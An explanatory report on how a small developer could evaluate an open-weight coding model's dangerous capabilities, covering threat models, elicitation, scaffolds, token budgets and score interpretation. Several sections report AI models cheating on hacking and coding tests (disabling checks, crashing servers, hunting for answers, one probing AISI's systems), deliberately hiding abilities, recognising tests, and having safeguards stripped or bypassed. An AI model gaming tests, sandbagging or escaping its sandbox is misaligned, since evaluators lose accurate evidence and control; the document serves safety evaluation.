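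The best-known list of dangers is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). ALLAI (2025), a Dutch policy organisation, summarises it as four risks that need particular attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter describe the chapter as a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It does not apply to most small developers, but they can still use the list. The Code leaves threat modelling to the developers who sign it, who must write scenarios for every risk they identify.

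METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) provides sample scenarios, tests and safeguards that anyone can copy and adapt. It also gives examples of unacceptable risk, such as a model that can carry out cyberattacks autonomously at a certain level of sophistication. But METR wrote the framework for a hypothetical frontier developer. A weaker model could fall well short of that level and still help a petty criminal adapt his software, so a small company that copied the wording might overlook the most likely danger from its own model.

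*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) offers a test that the engineers could run. It matches 19 public benchmarks to the Code's four risks and provides software, built on Inspect, that runs 1,188 items from them. The researchers had to decide which specific harms belong under each legal risk, and then which benchmarks give the clearest evidence about each harm. A small team that downloads the software doesn't have to make those choices itself, though the researchers acknowledge that reasonable experts may disagree with them.

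The way the project combines its results shows why the team would still need to think about its own release. Each model gets a safety score $s$ for how well it behaves and a score $c$ for its general capability, both out of 100. The dashboard combines them as

$$\text{score} = s^{1-w}(100-c)^{w}$$

where a higher result means less risk and the user chooses the weight $w$. Suppose that a strong, well-behaved model has $s = 80$ and $c = 50$, and a weak, careless one has $s = 50$ and $c = 20$. If $w = 0$, only behaviour counts, and the strong model wins by 80 to 50. If $w = 1$, only capability counts, and the weak model wins by 80 to 50. They tie at $w = 0.5$.

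A hosted service might justify a low $w$, because its customers have to take the model's behaviour as it is. For open weights, $w$ should be close to 1, because users can remove the good behaviour. But $c$ measures general capability, not skill at hacking or biology, so the company would still need a separate test of the ability it is worried about. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes safety benchmarks for these risks as still in development. The dashboard's users may not notice the score's limits. In a small survey, 20 of 21 people said they understood what the score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent.

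AI 800-1 gives the most help with the threat model, though it contains no software. It describes types of attacker, from a lone amateur to an organised group with money and laboratory access, and explains which kinds of test suit which purpose. It also acknowledges that developers may not have the necessary expertise or any way to get it. For chemistry and biology, it says that detailed threat models are needed mainly when an AI model might give malicious people abilities they could not get before. Otherwise, a developer can usually compare its model with an existing one whose risks people understand better.

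The two engineers could make that comparison for hacking. They would run the same challenges on their own model and on GLM-5.2, with equal effort on both, and compare the results question by question. If their model did clearly worse, they would have a reasonable argument that publishing it adds little risk. But if every developer used this argument, each could release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, and every release would look acceptable next to the one before. The argument also fails if nobody has properly studied the older model.

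In August 2026, NIST published a draft with a different purpose, the *TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2), which sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment of any AI system. An organisation begins with its own objectives and then decides what to measure and how. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this with "one-size-fits-all tests". A commentator in Corporate Compliance Insights welcomes the approach because organisations can become good at proving they completed an assessment "without necessarily demonstrating that the right risk was assessed". The method should help engineers who already know which dangers worry them, but it is less useful to a team that needs to be told which dangers to consider.

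Large companies and Chinese institutes have also published lists. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compares the EU Code with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has assessed models in seven areas, including hacking, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cover 94 categories of risk and provide tests that anyone can download. They tested 22 models with and without five methods of getting past refusals. Meta's Llama models looked robust when asked directly but gave far more unsafe answers when these methods were used.

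Using the 94 categories may be the easiest way for a small team to cover many dangers at once, but they range from hate speech and the environment to catastrophic loss of control, so the team would again have a long list and only two weeks to work through it. Borrowed threat models work best as a first draft. The engineers can take a published description of a criminal gang, remove what does not apply to a coding model, and add what they know about their own release. This seems feasible for hacking because so much information about attackers is public.

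### Tests that nobody publishes

Sharing works less well in biology, where a good test can itself be dangerous. A realistic test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would have to include some of the steps, and anyone could use the answer sheet as instructions. AI 800-1 suggests that developers can usually publish their general methods and broad categories of attacker. It advises more caution with detailed scenarios, newly discovered routes to harm and information about specific pathogens, which may be suitable to share only with a limited group. A small developer outside that group gets an outline of the threat model but not the details it needs to decide what to test.

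Researchers can avoid part of this problem by testing a safe substitute. For example, they might test whether a model helps people make a harmless virus that is technically similar to a dangerous one. But somebody has to show that success at the safe task predicts success at the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking each substitute against other safe tasks that resemble it. They suggest that performance on the substitute should explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance on those tasks before anyone relies on it for less similar ones. A substitute could meet that threshold and still leave nearly three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and researchers have not yet tried the check widely.

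The public biology tests that remain are often easier than the real work. According to AI 800-1, the best models already match human experts on many of these easier tasks, so a high score is weak evidence that a model could help make a weapon. A low score is more informative, because if the company's coding model does badly on simple biology questions, even after a serious attempt to get good answers, it is unlikely to guide anyone through difficult laboratory work. Someone could later train an open-weight model on biology data, but that takes effort and skill, and they could start from other open-weight models instead. Public tests may therefore be enough to show that a weak model is unlikely to help, but a strong model needs tests that a small company cannot get on its own.

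### Reading and asking instead of testing

In 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued for doing much of this work without running tests. In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues wanted the UK government to start by reviewing the scientific literature and consulting experts. They were writing about specialised software, such as programs that design proteins, and accepted that evaluations were important for general-purpose frontier models.

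Their first reason was that biological programs vary so much that the government would need many different tests. A test of whether a protein-design program can produce new toxins is useless for a program that assembles genomes. The government would also struggle to decide which programs to test first. With chatbots, officials could concentrate on a few large companies and the models that took the most computing power to train, but biological programs come from many universities and firms, and some of the best need fairly little computing power. Nobody knew which step in making a weapon was the hardest, so nobody knew which kind of program would help an attacker most.

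Smith and colleagues still saw a use for tests. If the reading and interviews identified a high-risk group of programs but left important questions unanswered, experts could probe those programs by hand. Any harmful ability they found could then become the basis of an automated test. The researchers thought this order would save money and avoid creating hazardous tests without good reason.

Later results support the argument for specialised biological software. CSIS describes a study from August 2026 in which researchers used AI models trained on genomes to design thousands of candidate viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. An assessor could learn from the published paper, without a separate safety test, that such models can design working viruses and that doing so took experts, specially trained models and extensive laboratory work.

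For general-purpose models, reading alone would have been less reliable. CSIS reports a UK study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for producing a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. For example, if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the group with the model would have. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a series of practical steps. An assessor who had seen only the first result might have greatly overestimated the danger, and one who had seen only the second might have missed the improvement in planning.

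The laboratory result does not prove safety. A trial with too few participants can miss a real effect, so Vaccaro and colleagues recommend trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. The models in the trial are also more than a year old. Few companies could afford to repeat such a trial for every new model, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trial results to predict how much a new model would help people, based on its scores on cheaper benchmarks. AI 800-1 offers a simpler version of this idea. If a laboratory trial has already measured how much one model helps, and a new model does much worse than that model on questions about laboratory problems, the new model's developer can reasonably conclude that its risk is manageable.

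These studies make the think tank's approach more practical for a small developer than it was in 2024, because there is now more to read and to compare a model with. The two engineers could read the main studies in a few days and test both their model and one that researchers have already studied on a public set of biology questions. They would still need an expert to judge whether the comparison was fair, but a conversation with a biologist is much easier to arrange than a laboratory trial.

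## Can a team without specialists find out what a model can really do?

Suppose the two engineers run 100 public hacking challenges on their coding model and it completes 12. The model may be bad at hacking, or it may have misread the format of a command, run out of time, or stopped to ask for permission when nobody was there to give it. Its score in Inspect would be 12% in every case. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes how AISI checks its own tests, notes that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would let the model solve more tasks.

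A test can also overestimate a model, for example if the model memorised the answers in training or found a loophole in the scoring, but a falsely reassuring underestimate is more likely. A model rarely finds hidden text on a target computer by accident, whereas dozens of small faults can stop it from doing so. The engineers also have only two weeks, while people who want to misuse an open-weight model can spend months improving its performance. The company's incentives make an underestimate harder to catch. Everyone is hoping for a low score, so nobody is likely to question one, whereas someone would look for a mistake behind a surprisingly high score because it would delay the release.

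Capability elicitation reduces this error. The engineers change the setup, see whether the model does better, and repeat.

### How testers get more out of a model

A tester usually starts with the prompt, asking the model to plan before it acts or showing it a solved example. Tools such as a command line let the model run code instead of predicting what it would do. Allowing more attempts helps most when the answers can be checked, as in hacking, where it is usually obvious whether an attack worked. More computing power lets the model work longer on each attempt. A better scaffold might have one copy of the model plan the work and another review it. The tester can also train the model further on examples of the task.

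Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared such methods by estimating how much extra training would have produced the same improvement. Suppose that a model trained with an amount of computing power $C$ scores 40% on a test, and a better prompt raises this to 55%. If a similar model would need $C' = 5C$ to score 55% with the old prompt, the prompt's "compute-equivalent gain" is $C'/C = 5$. These are some of their estimates:

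| Method | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | About 10 times as much |
| Tools | Training a model to use a web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering test | Unchanged |
| More attempts | Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 200 times as much |
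| Scaffold | An agent that explores several solutions and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a coding test | About 80 times as much |
| Further training | Learning from a stronger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | Unchanged, after training that costs about 2.5% of the original |

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives a similar figure, stating that elicitation can match a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. AISI attributes this only to "research", but the figure appears to come from Davidson and colleagues, who found that most methods were worth more than a fivefold increase and some more than a twentyfold increase.

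The original estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers instead of running experiments, and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the estimates are lower bounds, so the true figure could be higher than 20. The models also date from 2023 or earlier, and developers have since built some of these methods into their products. Modern reasoning models, for instance, work step by step without being asked. The figure is good evidence that elicitation can matter a great deal, but the engineers cannot use it to work out how far their 12% is from the model's true ability.

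### Part science, part craft

AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft". In the scientific part of its protocol, testers measure a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a small pilot, and record the changes that failed as well as those that worked. Any careful engineer could follow these instructions. The craft includes writing prompts, designing scaffolds and noticing when a model is using its tools badly. AISI has a working group for this part and treats some of its advice as provisional. It also warns that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so a prompt that works well for GLM-5.2 may do little for the company's model.

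For a beginner, the most valuable rule is probably the one about dividing up the test. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of ten members including the UK, the US and the EU, recommends a three-way split and refers readers to AISI's protocol for the details. With 100 hacking challenges, the engineers might divide them like this:

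- **Exploratory set, 4 challenges.** The engineers watch the model attempt these and get a feel for what goes wrong.
- **Tuning set, 72 challenges.** They use these to compare prompts, tools and scaffolds.
- **Final set, 24 challenges.** They don't look at these until they have settled on a setup, and they report only this score.

The split prevents testers from reporting a setup's score on the same questions they used to choose it. Suppose the engineers try 20 prompts, and the model would complete 30% of such challenges in the long run with any of them. On 100 challenges, each prompt's score will vary by luck, and the best of the 20 will typically score about 39%. Reporting that figure would overstate the model's ability, because the same prompt would score about 30% on average on challenges the engineers had kept back.

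This mistake makes a model look more dangerous, but that isn't always the safer error, because the engineers also want to compare their model with GLM-5.2. If they report the best of 20 prompts for GLM-5.2 but try only one on their own model, theirs will look weaker by comparison, and they may release it for that reason. A prompt that suits only the questions they practised on can also convince them that they have finished eliciting when they have barely begun.

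Splitting a small test makes the final estimate less precise. If the model completes 30% of the 24 final challenges, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 48%. The International Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, so the engineers could reasonably keep back 50 challenges instead. That would narrow the interval to about 17% to 43% but leave them fewer challenges to learn from.

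The guide also leaves out much of what the company needs. It covers question-and-answer tests, and many of its practices apply to agents too, but it doesn't cover the scaffolds and sandboxes that the hacking test depends on, leaving those to other documents.

### Which failures to fix

In 2024, METR published example guidelines for eliciting agents that help with some of the craft. Testers sort failures into three groups and treat each differently:

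| Kind of failure | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent's software cuts off the end of the instructions, or the model hands in its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left | Fix it wherever it appears, even in the final set |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it in the tuning set, but leave it alone in the final set |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Either treatment is acceptable |

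Evaluators fix spurious failures because an attacker would fix them too. METR suggests that an attentive person who can follow complex instructions should be able to recognise a model's bad habits without knowing the subject. If so, the company's engineers could correct many of the failures behind their 12% without knowing how to hack.

METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation in this way, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". Newcomers can also find it hard to tell real failures from spurious ones. If the model tries one attack, fails and stops, an engineer who has never broken into a network could easily conclude that it had reached its limit, while a professional hacker might see that a small change to the command would have worked.

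METR also recommends trying the whole procedure on a model whose abilities are already known. The company could use GLM-5, which has a reported score of 43.2% on CyberGym. If the engineers run it on a random sample of the same tasks and get 15%, something is probably wrong with their setup. A score near 43% would mean they had roughly matched Z.ai's elicitation, although Z.ai may not have found the model's limit either.

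### One model in three scaffolds

The ready-made tests in Inspect Evals do not include this tuning. Abbas and colleagues want results comparable with published scores, but a setup designed to match an old result may not show everything a new model can do.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) shows how much difference the scaffold can make. Starace, an independent researcher, used Inspect to run five models on 139 tasks from GAIA, which tests general skills such as browsing the web and reading files. Each model attempted each task three times in each of three scaffolds. The first was the unmodified agent from Inspect Evals, which alternates between thinking and acting. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a complete plan before using any tools.

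On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with the Inspect Evals agent and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These scores exclude runs that failed because of a software fault on the provider's side. Counting those runs as failures narrows the gap from 28 points to 14. GPT-5.5's gap on the same tasks was 6 points.

The Inspect Evals agent also had different tools from the other two, including a web browser instead of a search tool. The tools, rather than the way the scaffold organised the work, may explain some of the gap. This hardly matters for the company, because anyone who had used the default agent would have got the lower score either way.

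Starace concludes that a score from a single scaffold is an estimate for that scaffold, not a property of the model. Running even one other scaffold shows whether the score is fragile. This can be cheap. From the costs Starace reports, three attempts at all 86 harder tasks with Gemini 3.1 Pro in the plan-first scaffold came to about $51. But the best scaffold for one model can be a bad choice for another. On the easier tasks, the plan-first scaffold gave Gemini one of its best results, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 23% with it, 23 points below its own best.

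Designing a good scaffold takes longer than running one. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its research on the length of tasks AI agents can complete. The company has four engineer-weeks for the entire evaluation.

### What academic papers leave out

Many people who publish tests of AI models are experts in medicine or law who don't specialize in drawing out what a model can do. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used an AI model to examine 18,574 papers that tested language models in five fields, including medicine and law. They compared the models in each paper with the best available at the time of testing, using an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, a larger gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

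The researchers had to estimate the test date for most papers. Among the 746 that stated the date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The gap also measures which models people chose, not how well they tested them. The evidence on elicitation covers what papers reported, and among papers on reasoning models with available full text, only 21.2% said whether the reasoning feature was switched on.

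Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, so they cannot say how many results would change with better elicitation. They illustrate how small losses could compound. If nine choices, such as the prompt, tools and scaffold, each preserved 95% of a model's ability and their effects multiplied, the test would show about 63% of it ($0.95^9$). At 90% each, it would show about 39%. In practice the choices interact, and a good one can make up for a bad one.

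The company should therefore be careful about using a published score for comparison. A paper might report that a popular open-weight model failed a hacking test without mentioning that the model's reasoning feature was off. The engineers can avoid this problem by running GLM-5.2 themselves.

### Letting the model work for longer

One of the simplest and most effective changes testers can make to hacking tests is to raise the limit on how many tokens, or fragments of words, a model can process in each attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports experiments that AISI ran alongside Irregular, an AI security company. AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt at a set of private hacking tasks. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

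Each doubling of the number of tokens added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is between four and five doublings, each adding about five points. A company that stopped testing at 2 million tokens could release such a model believing that it almost always failed.

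AISI's *More compute, more capability* later estimated how long a hacking task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by the time a skilled human needs. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the most demanding ones first.

More computing power does not help on every benchmark. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five attempts per task and computing budgets at or above the usual levels. The table shows the average gain on four of the benchmarks from raising the usual budget to the largest tested.

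| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The software-engineering gain was small partly because testers already use large token budgets on those tasks. On the 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even AISI's figures underestimate what the models could do with more tokens.

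The models also did better when they were told whether their answer was right and could try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. A criminal practising on a copy of the victim's software gets the same kind of feedback, so the company's hacking test should tell the model whether it has found the hidden text and let it keep trying if it has not.

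To choose a budget, the engineers can plot the success rate against the number of tokens used. METR (2026) suggests that a plain score is adequate if the curve is nearly flat, but that a measure of ability has to account for spending if the score keeps rising. The largest budgets are affordable for a small test. AISI's attempts with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 24 final challenges would cost about $1,200. One attempt at each of the 72 tuning challenges would cost about $720 for each setup the engineers wanted to compare at full length.

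### Can elicitation come in a package?

These results support the hope that toolmakers can do much of the elicitation for everyone. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used the same simple methods for every model. They raised the budget, allowed repeated submissions, and used a standard Inspect feature that summarises earlier work when it no longer fits in the model's context window. An engineer can do all of this without knowing how to attack a network. If toolmakers made generous budgets and better scaffolds the default, users would benefit without needing to know why the old settings were inadequate.

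Software can also search for better prompts. One AI model rewrites the instructions, a program tests each version, and the search continues from the best ones. The International Network accepts this as an alternative to writing prompts by hand. Automated search makes the final set even more important, because the more prompts it tries, the more luck is likely to inflate the best score. In the earlier example with 100 challenges, the best of 200 equally good prompts would typically score about 43%, even though the true figure was 30%.

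*The Safety Gap Toolkit* packages another part of the work, which is to test an open-weight model both with and without its safeguards. It measures two things:

- **Accuracy.** The model answers nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions are harmless in themselves but test related knowledge.
- **Compliance.** The model responds to 1,111 dangerous requests, and a judge model records how often it complies.

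The toolkit multiplies the two results to estimate "effective dangerous capability". For example, a model with 80% accuracy that complies with 4% of the requests scores 0.03. If removing its safeguards raised compliance to 90%, it would score 0.72, and its safety gap would be the difference, 0.69.

The researchers tested models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while the modified ones complied with up to 95%. Accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the safeguards had hidden the models' knowledge without removing it. The gap was wider for larger models because they knew more. A developer that tested only the original versions would have seen almost no increase in danger with size.

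This result is useful to the company, and its engineers could get a similar one for their own model by running the toolkit. But the score is only a proxy, since a model that complied with everything and guessed at random among four answers would get 25% accuracy and score 0.25. The hacking questions are also only a written exam, so the engineers would still need to run the hacking challenges on a version of the model that does not refuse. If they trained the model themselves, they may have a copy from before its safety training.

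The method used to remove the safeguards also affects the result. One method in the study lowered the quality of the models' answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points in most cases, while another left it almost unchanged. A team that used only the first method could mistake this damage for a lack of ability. The team could catch the mistake by testing the modified model on ordinary tasks, which the toolkit does automatically.

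### Do newer models need less skill?

It seems plausible that they would. A model that plans its own work should not need a tester to tell it how. Starace predicted that the most capable models would depend least on their scaffold, and the results for Anthropic's three models were mixed. These figures exclude the runs affected by the software fault:

| Model, from least to most capable | Gap between scaffolds, easier tasks | Gap, harder tasks |
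|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

The prediction held on the easier tasks but failed on the harder ones, where Opus gained the most from a better scaffold. The harder tasks matter more here because a danger test measures what a model can do at its limit. Starace ran every model with its reasoning feature off, so the results may exaggerate how much help a model needs when it can plan properly.

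McFadyen and colleagues compared successive generations of models and found that newer ones usually achieved more with large budgets. A fixed, modest budget may therefore understate a new model's ability more than an older model's. Irregular and AISI first saw this clearly in models released in November 2025. Since the best open-weight models are only months behind, the company should expect the same from any model it builds on one of them.

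Clever prompting may thus matter less for newer models, but they may need more computing power and, on hard tasks, at least as much care over the scaffold. This is fairly good news for a small team, which can buy computing power more easily than it can hire a specialist. None of these studies compared how well novices and specialists draw out the same model's abilities, which would be the most direct way to find out how much the specialist adds.

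### Abilities that a model hides

A model could also do badly on purpose, for instance if it has learned that a high score on a test of dangerous abilities leads to restrictions. Ordinary elicitation assumes that the model is trying, and better tools may not help if it isn't. Researchers have studied this by building models that hide an ability until someone enters a password. In *The Elicitation Game*, prompts alone could bring out the hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions. In another experiment, only further training worked on the models with the most robust hiding. The paper recommends further training where possible and a combination of prompting techniques otherwise.

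The company can follow this advice more easily than many outside testers, because it has the model's weights and its engineers know how to train models. But someone would have to produce good examples of completed hacking tasks for the training. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* points out that testers could still underestimate a model trained on human examples, because its own strategies may be better than the ones it learns to imitate. For a small company's coding model, a broken tool or a small budget is much more likely to explain a low score than deliberate failure.

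### Knowing when to stop

METR's guidelines let testers stop once they have dealt with the five main causes of failure, even if new ones keep appearing. The testers should then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Specialists who sign this have considered and ruled out many possible improvements, but the company's engineers could sign it honestly just because they had not heard of them. METR suggests checking the declaration by asking another team to beat the score, and some developers might invite the public to try.

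A model may later exceed the best score it can get today. AISI lists new agent software among the outside developments that can bring out new abilities in a model after its release. Further training can also improve a model, and Davidson and colleagues found that it typically cost less than 1% of the original training. They therefore suggest a safety buffer, meaning that a developer takes precautions before its model reaches the level the developer considers dangerous.

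After testing both models with equal effort, the engineers could add a margin of safety by giving their own model a larger budget and a second scaffold while leaving GLM-5.2's setup unchanged. If their model still did clearly worse, they would have a stronger case for publishing the weights. If it caught up, a customer with a few hundred dollars and a better scaffold could probably get it to that level too.

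## Can a non-specialist tell what a score means?

The engineers have tested both models on 100 new hacking challenges. GLM-5.2 completed 70 and the company's model completed 64. The chief executive asks whether that is good enough to publish the weights. The international guide that recommends dividing up the test does not cover interpreting the results, so the engineers have to work out for themselves what a six-point gap means.

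A non-specialist can't tell what the scores mean from the numbers alone. Some of their model's 36 failures may be challenges it never really attempted, and some of GLM-5.2's successes may have come from tricks that needed no hacking. The gap between the two models' scores could also be due to luck.

### Failures without a real attempt

AISI found many empty failures when it searched 6,390 transcripts from its private hacking tests. AISI had given nine models ten attempts at each of 71 tasks. It referred to the models by code names, such as B4, and did not identify their two developers.

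In at least 30% of B4's attempts, nearly all its messages were refusals along the lines of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", usually entered into the tool for submitting answers. B4 used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The scale of the problem was visible in a graph of transcript lengths, where about 30% of B4's transcripts clustered around 800 messages.

B5 refused in 10% of its transcripts, and 31% contained a warning that the request broke its developer's usage policy. (AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter account of the study, attributes the 10% and a rounded 30% to two different agents.) Other models started work but gave up. A1 ended one attempt with a message that began "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration". A3 and A4 hardly used their reasoning feature, although the testers had set it to high.

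Failures like these could reverse the company's result. Suppose its model refused 20 of the 100 challenges and GLM-5.2 refused none. The model's 64 successes would then come from 80 attempts, a success rate of 80%, and it would look more capable than GLM-5.2. The engineers would know to rerun the other 20 on a version that does not refuse before reporting a rate, because the model may have refused the hardest challenges.

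*Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026), by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, examines why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points below its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, on the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. In Transluce's own runs, the gap was 11.4 points. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of its runs, compared with 29% for the older one, and the instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one scored 7 points higher. That comparison leaves out the slowest tasks, so it doesn't prove that the newer model is better overall, but the original gap was clearly a poor measure of skill. Docent, Transluce's tool for analysing transcripts, pointed to the timeouts in under an hour, but the people using it were the ones who had built it.

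Refusals and timeouts are easy to recognise in a transcript, but a model's claim that the task is impossible is harder to judge because it is occasionally correct.

### Successes that needed no skill

Models also pass tests by cheating. Hamin and Edelman, two researchers at CAISI, searched the agency's old transcripts for cases in which a model exploited a gap between the skill that a task should measure and the way the task works. The model may find the answer somewhere it should not look, or satisfy the automatic scorer without doing the job. Their 2025 study gives these rates:

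| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of transcripts with a successful cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Searched the internet for the hidden text or a walkthrough | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | Looked up a newer version of the code, with the repair already in it | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Switched off a check so that the code would pass | 0.2% |
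| CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench (attacking known flaws) | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

The true rates may be higher, because the search could have missed some cases. CAISI also found that several models had cheated on CVE-Bench by exploiting the same loopholes in a few of its 15 tasks. If both models in the company's comparison use the same loophole, the error largely cancels out. But if only GLM-5.2 uses it, GLM-5.2 looks more capable than it is, and the company's model looks safer to release.

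One of CAISI's examples shows how a beginner could misread a result. GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw to trap a server in an endless loop, but instead it sent random data until the server stopped responding. An engineer with no hacking experience would see that the server went down after an attack command, and might well count the attempt as a success. A security professional would recognise a crude flooding attack, which doesn't show whether the model can exploit the flaw.

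Models try to cheat much more often than they succeed. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for five OpenAI and Anthropic models between 7.8% of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4). AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and it knows of no successful cheating in the results it has reported.

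It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI saw no such trend among the models it tested and thinks that training methods matter a lot. But NIST describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks, so a model could succeed only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. AISI compared only a handful of models, all close to the frontier, so it could easily have missed a trend.

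Cheating can make a score almost meaningless. METR (2026) estimated the length of task, in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours) if METR counted cheating as failure, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR considers none of these figures reliable. METR had the expertise to recognize that the measurement had failed, though not to fix it. A beginner who had calculated only one of the two estimates would have had no warning that it was unreliable.

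The engineers run the test offline, so a model cannot cheat by looking up walkthroughs. They should also check that the sandbox does not contain the answers, since CAISI once found that agents had discovered a solution in a configuration file. They could also add a few impossible challenges, because any "success" on those must be a cheat. These should stay offline too, because when AISI accidentally gave a model an unsolvable task, the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems.

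### The same questions in another format

A score for behaviour can change a great deal when only the format of the questions changes. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports that the same model scored 83% safe on multiple-choice questions about social bias and 99% safe on the same questions without the answer options.

Gringras had set out to study scaffolds. The main experiment tested six models in 62,808 trials, running each model alone and in three scaffolds. One scaffold, which split each question between several calls to the model, lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points, or about one extra failure for every 14 questions. An engineer who saw that result would reasonably have concluded that the scaffold made models less safe.

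However, the splitting had also dropped the list of possible answers, which turned multiple-choice questions into open ones. When Gringras passed the list on to each call, the models recovered 40% to 89% of the loss. In a separate comparison, with 4,400 trials of five models, changing the format shifted scores by 5 to 20 points. When the format stayed the same, changing the scaffold typically moved the score by less than 2 points.

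The large differences between scaffolds in the previous section came from difficult tasks that a better scaffold helped models complete, while Gringras measured bias, flattery, truthfulness and unnecessary refusals. The average still hides some big effects. On the flattery questions, the splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama's by 18.8. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models tested, so an independent repeat would be useful.

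The engineers can deal with format fairly easily. Their customers will ask a coding assistant open questions, so an open format is the better guide. Asking a sample of the questions in both formats would show how much the format matters. Published scores are a poor comparison here too, because reports often leave out the test conditions. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) rated 20 evaluation reports on advanced models from 0 to 2 for how fully they explained different parts of the work. The overall average was 0.86, but the average for the testers' resources and access to the model was only 0.35.

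### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well in a test because it has recognised that it is being tested, as Barnett and Thiergart warned. Researchers call such recognition "evaluation awareness", and trivial clues can prompt it. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions that error messages in AgentHarm, the test of harmful requests in Inspect Evals, showed models a folder path containing the word "benchmark".

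A program can search transcripts for words such as "test" or "scenario". If a model writes that it is probably in a safety test, the engineers have good reason to distrust its behaviour score. If the search finds nothing, they have learned much less, because a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it.

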